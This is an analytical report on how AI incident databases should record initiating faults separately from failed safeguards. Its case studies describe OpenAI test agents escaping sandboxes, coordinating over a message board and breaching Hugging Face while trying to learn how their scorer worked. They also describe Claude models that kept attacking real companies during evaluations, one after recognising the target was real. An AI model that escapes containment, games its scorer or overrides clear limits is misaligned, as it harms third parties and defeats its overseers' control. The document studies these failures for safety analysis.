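Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that can act through software tools. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report on 26 August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

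In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could use an internal service for installing software. They exploited unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used the service to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

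#### Incentive or isolation

One possible initiating fault is the goal the agents had learned to pursue. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward. Similar behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In ExploitGym, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This is a specification failure because the agents pursued a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to measure their skill.

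OpenAI and the outside investigators emphasise different motives for the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags themselves. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. The remedy depends on the motive, even though the code is the same on either account. Hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

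The other candidate is the failure of isolation, but it is better to record this as a failed barrier, because OpenAI had set up the isolation to contain whatever its agents did. A security engineer might well start from the flaws in the software service, since without them the agents would have stayed inside. But those flaws did not make any agent look for a way out, and an agent that kept to its task would have used the service harmlessly.

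This barrier differs from a valve or an alarm because the fault went looking for its weaknesses. Suppose that an agent working alone had one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out, which would give the barrier a confidence level of 3 in the ARAMIS scheme. If 1,200 agents each tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

If the agents share a message board, all of them could use one agent's success. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a failure rate measured on single agents can't be applied to a barrier against hundreds of cooperating agents. The fault and the barrier still belong in separate fields, although here the fault also caused the barrier to fail.

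#### Safeguards in several states

| Safeguard | State |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | In place, and defeated |
| Filters on dangerous cyber activity | Switched off so that the test could measure full ability |
| Production instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Not applied to these tests |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, but not on these tests |
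| Staff response to early warnings | Partial |
| Security alert on 19 July | Worked, after the attack |

The first warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the software service for messages and as a route into the network, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

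Three days then passed before the attack on Hugging Face, which was ample time for a person to intervene. OpenAI estimates that its reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the August version of the monitor, after staff had studied the attack, and it covers only detection. On 27 June people had received an alert, identified the cause and let the agents carry on, so one more alert might not have been enough.

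OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery.

Under any reading of the definition, people could not adequately monitor or control these agents, so an annotator would almost have to apply the assurance code. But that one code would cover a barrier the agents defeated, filters OpenAI had deliberately turned off, a monitor it had not extended to these tests, and an alert that people misjudged.

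#### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, along with the messages. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and questions and could remove non-public information. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

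Their evidence covers the fault, meaning the agents' conduct. They were not asked to confirm OpenAI's account of the incident or examine its investigation process, so what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which missed them. Those admissions are credible because they are embarrassing. OpenAI's statement that its production safeguards would have flagged the attack deserves more caution, because it reassures customers and rests on tests that OpenAI ran itself afterwards.

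Press coverage can bias the record towards the failed safeguards, as it could after the Tempe crash. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of the runs. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a flag.

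Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing. The prompt also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the target |
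|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised each time that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
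| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

#### A missing barrier that starts the sequence

OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked for, whereas Anthropic's models had instructions to attack. In a sealed environment, the commands Anthropic's models ran would have been a routine test. Until a model had evidence that its target was real, the main departure from the plan was the open connection. The isolation was a barrier that should have been there but never was, and its absence also started the sequence that led to harm.

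Any work that is dangerous by design and safe only because something contains it can fail in this way. If a dangerous virus grown in a laboratory escapes because a contractor forgot to install the air filter, investigators will not look for a fault in the virus. The worker's burn in the Tripod example was similar, because the pipe was supposed to be hot.

A missing barrier can reasonably count as the initiating fault if the activity it should have contained went as planned and somebody intended the barrier to be there. The case of the delivery robot with an inattentive operator fails the first condition, because the robot wasn't supposed to drive at a door. The second condition keeps annotators from treating every precaution they can imagine as a fault. Anthropic's prompt is good evidence that the barrier was intended, because it shows that the company believed the environment was sealed.

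The prompt was false only because the connection was open, so the false prompt and the open connection are one mistake. Recording the prompt as the fault (a misleading input that caused a robustness failure) and the connection as the failed barrier would count that mistake twice. The lack of any limit on targets is a separate omission, and Anthropic thinks that stating the limits clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

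#### Whether the models were also at fault

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The company found no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own.

This judgement fits the early part of each run better than the later part. Anthropic writes that models that recognised a real system and kept going did so because they took it to be part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. The internal model had the same open connection and stopped, so the connection alone doesn't explain why the others continued. Anthropic warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

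A test in which nothing was misconfigured provides better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so missing isolation can't explain the series of unauthorised actions the model took there. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of "misalignment of this severity", which is hard to reconcile with a mainly operational failure.

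The record for Opus 4.7 should therefore include a second fault, a specification failure that began when the model recognised that it was dealing with a real company and kept seeking the flag at that company's expense. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it reasoned its way out of a correct suspicion, though Anthropic thinks it went too far. The missing isolation explains most of what happened with the internal model, although Anthropic would have preferred the model to stop sooner.

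#### Three months without detection

The earliest of these breaches happened in April, and Anthropic discovered all of them on 24 July. The company names several measures that might have prevented them or revealed them sooner, including checking every internet connection before testing and monitoring the logs live. It had also turned off its usual misuse filters and monitoring to measure what the models could do. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed them either.

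An assurance code would add more here than in the other incidents, because without it the open connection might not be recorded at all. But the same code would also cover the three months without detection. A single tick would represent both the fault that started the breaches and the safeguard that failed to reveal them, so the incident would be undercounted. If the annotator also recorded a specification failure for Opus 4.7, the assurance label would look like one more failed safeguard added to a fault.

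The AI-generated explanation in the OECD monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to the models malfunctioning because of the misconfigured environments. But a model that attacks what it was instructed to attack has not obviously malfunctioned, and the misconfiguration was in the test environment rather than in the model.

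### The four records compared

| Incident | Initiating fault | From onset to detection | What "assurance" adds | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Training rewards favoured agreeable answers | About 3 days | Nothing | Users saw the flattery |
| Claude bugs | Three software defects | Several weeks for the first bug | Slow detection, without its length | Users complained of worse answers |
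| Hugging Face attack | Agents sought a passing score by cheating | 11 days from renewed internet access | One label for several different failures | METR and Redwood studied the agents' conduct |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Missing isolation, plus some of the models' own conduct | About 3 months | The fault and the missed detection together | The UK institute observed one of the models in a separate test |

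Time to detection is useful because two annotators can agree on it while disagreeing about the fault, but it depends on the starting point. For the Hugging Face attack, it is 11 days, or almost eight weeks if counted from the first forbidden internet access that staff noticed in late May.

The two-part record works well when the safeguard could have been defective for a long time without causing harm. Anthropic's weak quality tests did no harm until a bug appeared, and OpenAI's launch rules did none until training produced a sycophantic model. The flaws in OpenAI's software service were also harmless until agents searched for them, but the record for that case must cover several safeguards in different states. The two-part record does not fit Anthropic's evaluations. Attacking was the models' ordinary work there, so the missing isolation could do harm without any other fault.

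Broken tasks contributed to both incidents of 2026, but they do not obviously belong under either the fault or the missed detection, because an impossible task is neither a wrong goal nor a missing safeguard. Such a task puts pressure on a model and so reveals what the model will do to succeed. OpenAI's agents gathered around tasks that no model had solved. In two of Anthropic's three exercises, the models targeted real companies when they had trouble reaching the fictional ones. In response, OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and Anthropic has added a test with no permitted solution.

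The verdicts depend on the developers' own accounts to different degrees. If Anthropic had misdescribed its three bugs, the incident would still be a set of technical faults that it was slow to find. For its misconfigured evaluations, the incident's code depends on whether the cause was an operational failure or a misaligned model, and the company making that judgment sells the model. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Annotators need these facts for the two halves of the record, and METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

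## Coding rules that keep the fault and the safeguard apart

Anyone who designs a coding scheme for AI incidents has to tell annotators what to do when a fault occurred and a safeguard also failed to stop it. There are at least four possible rules:

- *One main cause:* Annotators choose a single code for each incident.
- *All that apply:* Annotators choose every code that fits. Analysts then report the share of incidents with each code, not the share of labels.
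- *Last resort:* Annotators use the assurance code only when they find no other fault.
- *Separate fields:* Annotators enter the initiating fault in one field and the state of each safeguard in others. The possible states are worked, failed, missing, not planned and unknown.

Three invented incidents show how much the choice matters:

- *Wrong dose:* A hospital's dosing program misreads an unusually formatted prescription and recommends ten times the right dose. The pharmacist who has to check every dose approves it without looking, and the patient falls ill. News reports don't mention whether the infusion pump had a dose limit.
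- *Deleted complaints:* A company tells an AI agent to reduce its backlog of complaints. The agent tries to delete them, but a permission check blocks the command.
- *Drone collision:* A survey drone is on its planned route when a rescue helicopter unexpectedly approaches. The drone has no sensor for other aircraft, and nobody intended it to have one. Its operator sends a stop command, a feature that the developer promised but never connected, and the drone hits the helicopter.

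| Rule | Wrong dose | Deleted complaints | Drone collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main cause | Robustness or assurance | Specification | Assurance |
| All that apply | Robustness and assurance | Specification | Assurance |
| Last resort | Robustness | Specification | Assurance |
| Separate fields | Fault: robustness. Pharmacist: failed. Pump limit: unknown | Fault: specification. Permission check: worked | Starting event: helicopter approaches. Stop command: missing. Aircraft sensor: not planned |

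If annotators choose every code that fits, they apply the assurance code to two of the three incidents. If they use it only as a last resort, they apply it to one. If they choose a single main cause, they apply it to one or two, depending on how they judge the pharmacist. Only the separate fields for the fault and the safeguard show that a safeguard saved the complaints.

### One main cause

A main-cause code records which factor the annotators considered most important for each incident. The totals add up to the number of incidents, which makes them easy to chart, but the annotators have to discard every other factor.

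The MIT taxonomy works this way. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the taxonomy's "entity" field gives the main cause as AI in 699 incidents, a human in 281 and something else in eight, for a total of 988. The intent and timing fields have the same total. None of these fields covers safeguards, although some of the taxonomy's risk categories come close, such as governance failure, lack of transparency and overreliance on AI.

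Overreliance falls under human-computer interaction, one of seven risk domains. The five largest domains contain 948 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm combined. Overreliance can therefore be the recorded risk in no more than 4% of incidents. The share in which somebody trusted a faulty system too much could be far higher, because annotators who can assign only one domain will often choose the one that describes the fault.

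Two published analyses disagree in this way about a real case. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take their English test for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a flagged test invalid only if two employees agreed, and they agreed on more than half of all tests. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) presents the case as a failure of model design, since the system did little to protect people from false accusations. Hoffmann presents it as a failure of human oversight, since the employees kept confirming accusations even though the flag rate was implausibly high. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a database with one code per incident would have to drop one of them.

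A company can take advantage of the rule by putting a person nominally in charge of its product. Hoffmann reports that US road safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's automation handed control to the driver less than one second before impact. Nobody can prevent a crash in that time, but a driver who was nominally in charge is easy to name as the main cause. If the company also publicises the driver's mistakes, annotators who work from news coverage may never learn about the late handover.

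### All that apply

When annotators can choose several codes, the totals show how many incidents had each feature. Hoffmann tested her list of six mechanisms of harm on a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them, or 44.5%, to AI failure.

The list includes both AI failures and failures of human oversight, and Hoffmann notes that they can occur together. It is less clear when an annotator should record both. One of her examples of an AI failure is an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care to people with disabilities. It made mistakes for more than 19% of them, and neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. This was also a lapse in oversight, at least in the everyday sense.

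Hoffmann also argues that if an AI system fails when people use it as instructed, the developer's evaluation, risk management and assurance practices must have been either ineffective or poorly implemented. She means assurance in the engineers' broad sense. But an annotator who accepted this reasoning and had an assurance code would add it to nearly all 89 incidents.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy of Pittaras and McGregor also mixes faults with obstacles to fixing them. Pittaras and McGregor explain that a system may have a "distributional bias", roughly a bias learned from its data, which its developers can't diagnose because of a "lack of transparency". GMF classes both as failure causes, but only the bias is a fault. The lack of transparency is a risk-influencing factor because it makes the fault harder to find. On the AI Incident Database's GMF page, lack of transparency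 is the third most common known failure, with 42 incidents, compared with 39 for distributional bias.

Other schemes could copy GMF's practice of recording confidence and evidence for each code. Annotators label a code "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they consider it probable, and they attach the news passage that supports it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of all codes were only potential. The figure for causes alone was probably higher, because goals are nearly always known. The average incident had 1.20 codes for the system's goals, 2.43 for its methods and 3.78 for its failure causes. If all the goals were known, about 61% of the codes for methods and causes were only potential.

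Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents with a list of 14 failure modes. They recorded every mode that applied, and their examples include both "malicious use" and "failure of safety guardrails". If a fraudster tricks a chatbot into writing a scam email, both codes fit, but the totals don't distinguish the act that started the sequence from the safeguard that didn't stop it.

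Readers can also misuse these totals by turning them back into shares of a whole. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* warns that its counts of different harms overlap because one incident can cause several. A similar warning beside a chart of causes would help, but it would not tell readers which codes describe faults and which describe safeguards. A scheme's designers could add that information by labelling each code as one or the other. This would take little work in an existing database, but the database would still leave out the safeguards that worked.

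### Assurance as a last resort

Coding assurance only when an incident has no other fault prevents all double counting, but it also leaves most failed safeguards out of the record. It omits the pharmacist's lapse in the wrong-dose incident and would omit the operator's in the Tempe crash.

If annotators use the assurance code only when they know of no other cause, the code partly measures their ignorance. In late August 2025, an outsider would have known that Claude's answers had got worse and that Anthropic had not fixed the problem, but not what had caused it. The incident would have qualified for the assurance code. Once Anthropic published its account of the three software bugs, annotators would have had to remove the code, although the facts about the company's monitoring in August were the same. Totals for recent incidents would therefore tend to include too many assurance failures,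 and removing the excess later would look like an improvement in assurance.

The rule also rewards secrecy. When a developer withholds technical details, specification and robustness failures are harder to find, so coders classify its incidents as assurance failures. A competitor with equally poor monitoring that explains its faults in detail will seem to have no assurance failures.

An alternative is to exclude everything outside the AI system. Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from a repository of more than 800 and focused on how the technology itself was connected to each failure, setting aside "meta" failures in its infrastructure or environment. Their taxonomy still covers safeguards, because many safeguards are part of the product. Its "missing safety features" category includes a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could switch off with a wave of the hand, with nothing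 to prevent them from doing so by accident.

The same category includes the Uber crash in Tempe. The NTSB listed Uber's weak oversight only as a contributing factor, although Raji and colleagues write that it gave a lack of safety measures as a probable cause. A rule based on whether a safeguard belongs to the product or its surroundings can't establish whether a missing or weak safeguard started the accident.

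### Separate fields

With separate fields, annotators record what started each incident and how each safeguard performed. The states need definitions that do not let annotators infer a failure from the harm alone:

| State | When annotators use it |
|---|---|
| Worked | The safeguard stopped the sequence or reduced the harm as intended |
| Failed | It was in place and could have acted in time, but didn't |
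| Missing | A law, plan, promise or established practice called for it, but nothing in place could do the job |
| Not planned | Nothing called for it |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't settle the question |

"Missing" safeguards include those that somebody switched off, such as the filters OpenAI disabled for its cyber tests, and those that existed only on paper. For example, a driver who gets control less than a second before impact counts as a missing safeguard, because the manufacturer's plan relied on a person who could not have acted in time. The distinction between "missing" and "not planned" follows McGrath's account of omissions, and annotators should name the standard that called for the safeguard.

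To limit the "not planned" entries, annotators could record only the safeguards that appear in the evidence, plus a short, fixed set of functions that they consider for every incident. These functions might be checking a system before release, blocking a dangerous action and stopping the system. An incident could then have at most three "not planned" entries, even if an annotator can think of more missing precautions.

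The fault field needs a rule about where the sequence begins. Usually it begins when the AI system malfunctions or pursues the wrong goal. If the system was doing what people had asked, the sequence begins with an outside event or a harmful decision, such as the helicopter's approach or a fraudster's plan. If there was no such event or decision, a missing safeguard may itself be the initiating fault, like the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations. Annotators then enter it only in the fault field. The drone's stop command stays among the safeguards, because its absence had done no harm until the helicopter came.

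The principle of one entry per malfunction also applies when a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. Annotators record a robustness failure and don't add a second entry for the chatbot's training to refuse such requests. They do add an entry for a failed safeguard if a separate program was supposed to screen the chatbot's answers.

#### A real case in separate fields

The ETS case roughly fits this format. The software's excessive flags go in the fault field, though experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, so it's uncertain how many flags were wrong. Raji and colleagues quote Britain's National Audit Office, which found that ETS declared 58% of 58,459 tests invalid and another 39% questionable. The employees who reviewed the flags therefore reduced the number of outright accusations but still confirmed many.

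The Home Office, which cancelled the visas, could have checked the results before acting, but it lacked the expertise and did not seek an expert opinion at that stage. An annotator would record this check as "missing" if a rule or an established practice required it, and as "not planned" otherwise. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though few of them had disproved the accusation. The appeals helped some people after the harm had begun, but it is unclear how many innocent people lost their appeals.

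When an incident involves thousands of people, annotators would need to record how often each safeguard worked and how often it failed, because a single state can't describe a safeguard that helped only some of them.

#### Partial precedents

CSET's second scheme avoids double counting by having no causal code. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a taxonomy that covers the type of harm, those affected, and the system's developer, task and autonomy. Neither the paper nor the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* includes a field for causative factors. The annotators still make one causal judgement, because an event counts as AI harm only if the harm would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. CSET applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped annotating.

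The scheme's autonomy field comes closest to recording a safeguard. At the middle level, a person "actively observes" the system and can override it. The field records supervision as an attribute of every incident, without calling it a cause. But an annotator who reads "actively observes" literally would record that the Tempe vehicle had no human oversight, because its operator was looking at her phone. The record would then be the same as if the company had assigned no operator.

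*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) coded what people did after AI incidents. It found explicit responses in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles and gave them 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 per article with a response. The labels include monitoring, testing and restrictions on a product's features. A remedy doesn't by itself show that a safeguard was missing, because a company that adds monitoring after an incident may not have neglected a duty to have it beforehand. Uber put a second person back in its test vehicles after the Tempe crash. That shows what Uber thought would help, but an annotator would still need to find out whether anything had called for a second person before the crash.

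#### How companies could exploit the fields

A company could make its record look cleaner by no longer promising safeguards. Analysts would then code its absent reviewers as "not planned", which sounds better than "missing", though its customers would be no safer. Analysts can limit this by also publishing the combined share of incidents in which a function had no working safeguard, whether or not anyone had promised one.

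A developer might also divide one safeguard into many, describing a single permission check as five layers of protection and claiming five successes when it blocks a command. Annotators should therefore give a safeguard its own entry only if it could have stopped or reduced the harm by itself. This rule is close to CCPS's requirement for prevention barriers.

Readers could also mistake the total number of failed safeguards for the number of incidents. If a patient gets the wrong dose after three people miss the error, that is one incident with three failed safeguards. Reporting the share of incidents with at least one failed safeguard avoids this mistake.

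### When the reports don't mention safeguards

Separate fields are useful only if annotators can fill them in, but most public reports contain little about safeguards. A journalist may describe a chatbot's bad advice without knowing whether the company had a filter, whether it was on, or whether an employee saw an alert, so annotators would repeatedly enter "unknown".

Experience with existing schemes supports this objection. CSET's first annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred in 44 of 100 incidents, and that is an easier question than whether a safeguard worked. Hoffmann could not tell in 48 of the 200 cases she sampled whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or used one built to cause harm, because too little was known about the system. She showed these cases separately in her chart instead of guessing.

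An annotator who doesn't know what safeguards existed has no better grounds for ticking an assurance box than for coding a safeguard as "failed". Separate fields at least show how much is unknown, but readers may ignore the unknown cases and calculate percentages from the rest. Those percentages would probably overstate how often safeguards failed, because reporters are more likely to mention a safeguard that failed than to mention that nobody had planned one.

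Suppose that in 100 incidents, one safeguard failed in 40 and nobody had planned it in the other 60. Reporters mention 32 of the 40 failures but only six of the 60 absences. Failures then make up 84% of the 38 known cases, although the true figure across all 100 incidents is 40%. An analyst who includes the 62 unknown cases can say only that the safeguard failed in between 32% and 94% of incidents, which is a wide range but includes the true figure.

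A database that relies on press reports may therefore get little from detailed safeguard fields in most records. It could ask annotators to record the initiating fault for every incident, and the safeguards only where there is an official investigation or a detailed account from the developer. The Tempe crash and the four incidents of 2025 and 2026 would qualify. These incidents would not be a representative sample, because investigators choose serious accidents and companies choose what to publish, so they would be more useful for learning how safeguards fail than for estimating how often they do.

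The extra work might be modest. Pittaras and McGregor report that annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident while inventing new codes, and about three to five minutes once suitable codes existed. Safeguard fields would probably take longer, since annotators would have to look for evidence of what a company had planned.

Developers could supply some of that evidence. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Hoffmann describes it, asks developers to work out the pathways by which a model might cause large-scale harm. A developer that does this before release should already know which safeguards it is relying on along each pathway. If it had to attach a list of those safeguards to any later incident report, annotators could tell whether a safeguard was planned but missing or never planned, without guessing.

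### Agreement between coders

It isn't known how reliably people would fill in these fields. Even for the codes that AI incident databases already use, figures for agreement between annotators are hard to find. Pittaras and McGregor don't give any for GMF. They propose treating disagreement as information because they expect annotators to disagree most about systems whose failures are hard to diagnose. That may be partly true, but annotators also disagree when a definition is vague, and a better definition would reduce only that kind of disagreement.

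MIT uses a language model to classify incidents and says the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT doesn't say how well two experts agree. If they agree on only half the incidents, a model that matches them is not very reliable.

Li and colleagues had two people practise coding together on a tenth of the incidents, code the rest independently and discuss every disagreement until they agreed. This probably improves the final codes, but it does not show how often the coders differed beforehand. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst where the reports left it unclear whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This assumption makes sense in a study of potential harm, but in a study of safeguards it would count some events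 that may have ended well as failures.

Someone could calculate agreement between annotators for CSET's second scheme, because two people classified each incident and the AI Incident Database has a page for an individual annotator's codes. The result would measure agreement on fields such as the level of harm, but we would learn little from it about faults and safeguards.

Any test of how well coders agree on the separate fields should report agreement on "unknown" on its own. Suppose two coders examine the same safeguard in 100 incidents. They both enter "unknown" in 80, agree on another state in 10 and disagree in 10. Their overall agreement is 90%, but it is only 50% in the 20 incidents where at least one of them reached a conclusion. The coders should also work from the original reports and identify the safeguards themselves, since the aviation studies suggest that people agree much more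 when someone else has already extracted the causes.

### Estimating a safeguard's failure rate

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper on how such systems might work in the United States, lists evaluating safety measures as one use of incident reports.

 
The reports that this paper has in mind can supply some of the failures, but a failure rate also requires the successes:

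failure rate per demand = failures ÷ (failures + successes)

A demand is any occurrence of a fault that the safeguard is supposed to stop. If an AI agent issues 400 forbidden commands in a year and the permission check blocks 396, the check has failed on four of 400 demands, or 1%.

Adding near misses would help only partly, because they exclude a safeguard's routine successes. Hoffmann and Frase define a near miss as an event in which only randomness, luck or an atypical intervention prevented harm. In their example, a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps out of the way. A permission check that routinely blocks a command is not an atypical intervention, so its successes wouldn't count as near misses. Data on those successes would have to come from the company's operating records.

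Even with good records, measuring a low failure rate takes many demands. If a safeguard fails independently with probability p on each demand, the chance of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1%, that chance falls below 5% only when n reaches 299, so a company would need about 300 successes in a row to claim with 95% confidence that its safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. The blowout preventers that Yang and Haugen discuss failed in five of 11 cases, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 17% to 77%.

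A company also needs to find the faults that its safeguard missed, including those that did no harm. One method is to audit a random sample of the system's outputs. Suppose the hospital audits a sample of the dosing program's recommendations and finds 50 errors, of which the pharmacist had already corrected 45. The estimated failure rate of the pharmacist's check is five in 50, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. The hospital doesn't need to know how many errors the program made overall, but the auditors must be able to find errors that the pharmacist can't.

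The pharmacist's failure rate also depends on the kind of fault. Of the 50 errors, 45 might be tenfold doses, of which the pharmacist caught 44, and five might be wrong drugs, of which the pharmacist caught one. If the developer then stops the program from recommending tenfold doses, this rate will rise from 10% to 80%, even though the pharmacist works as before and the patients are safer.
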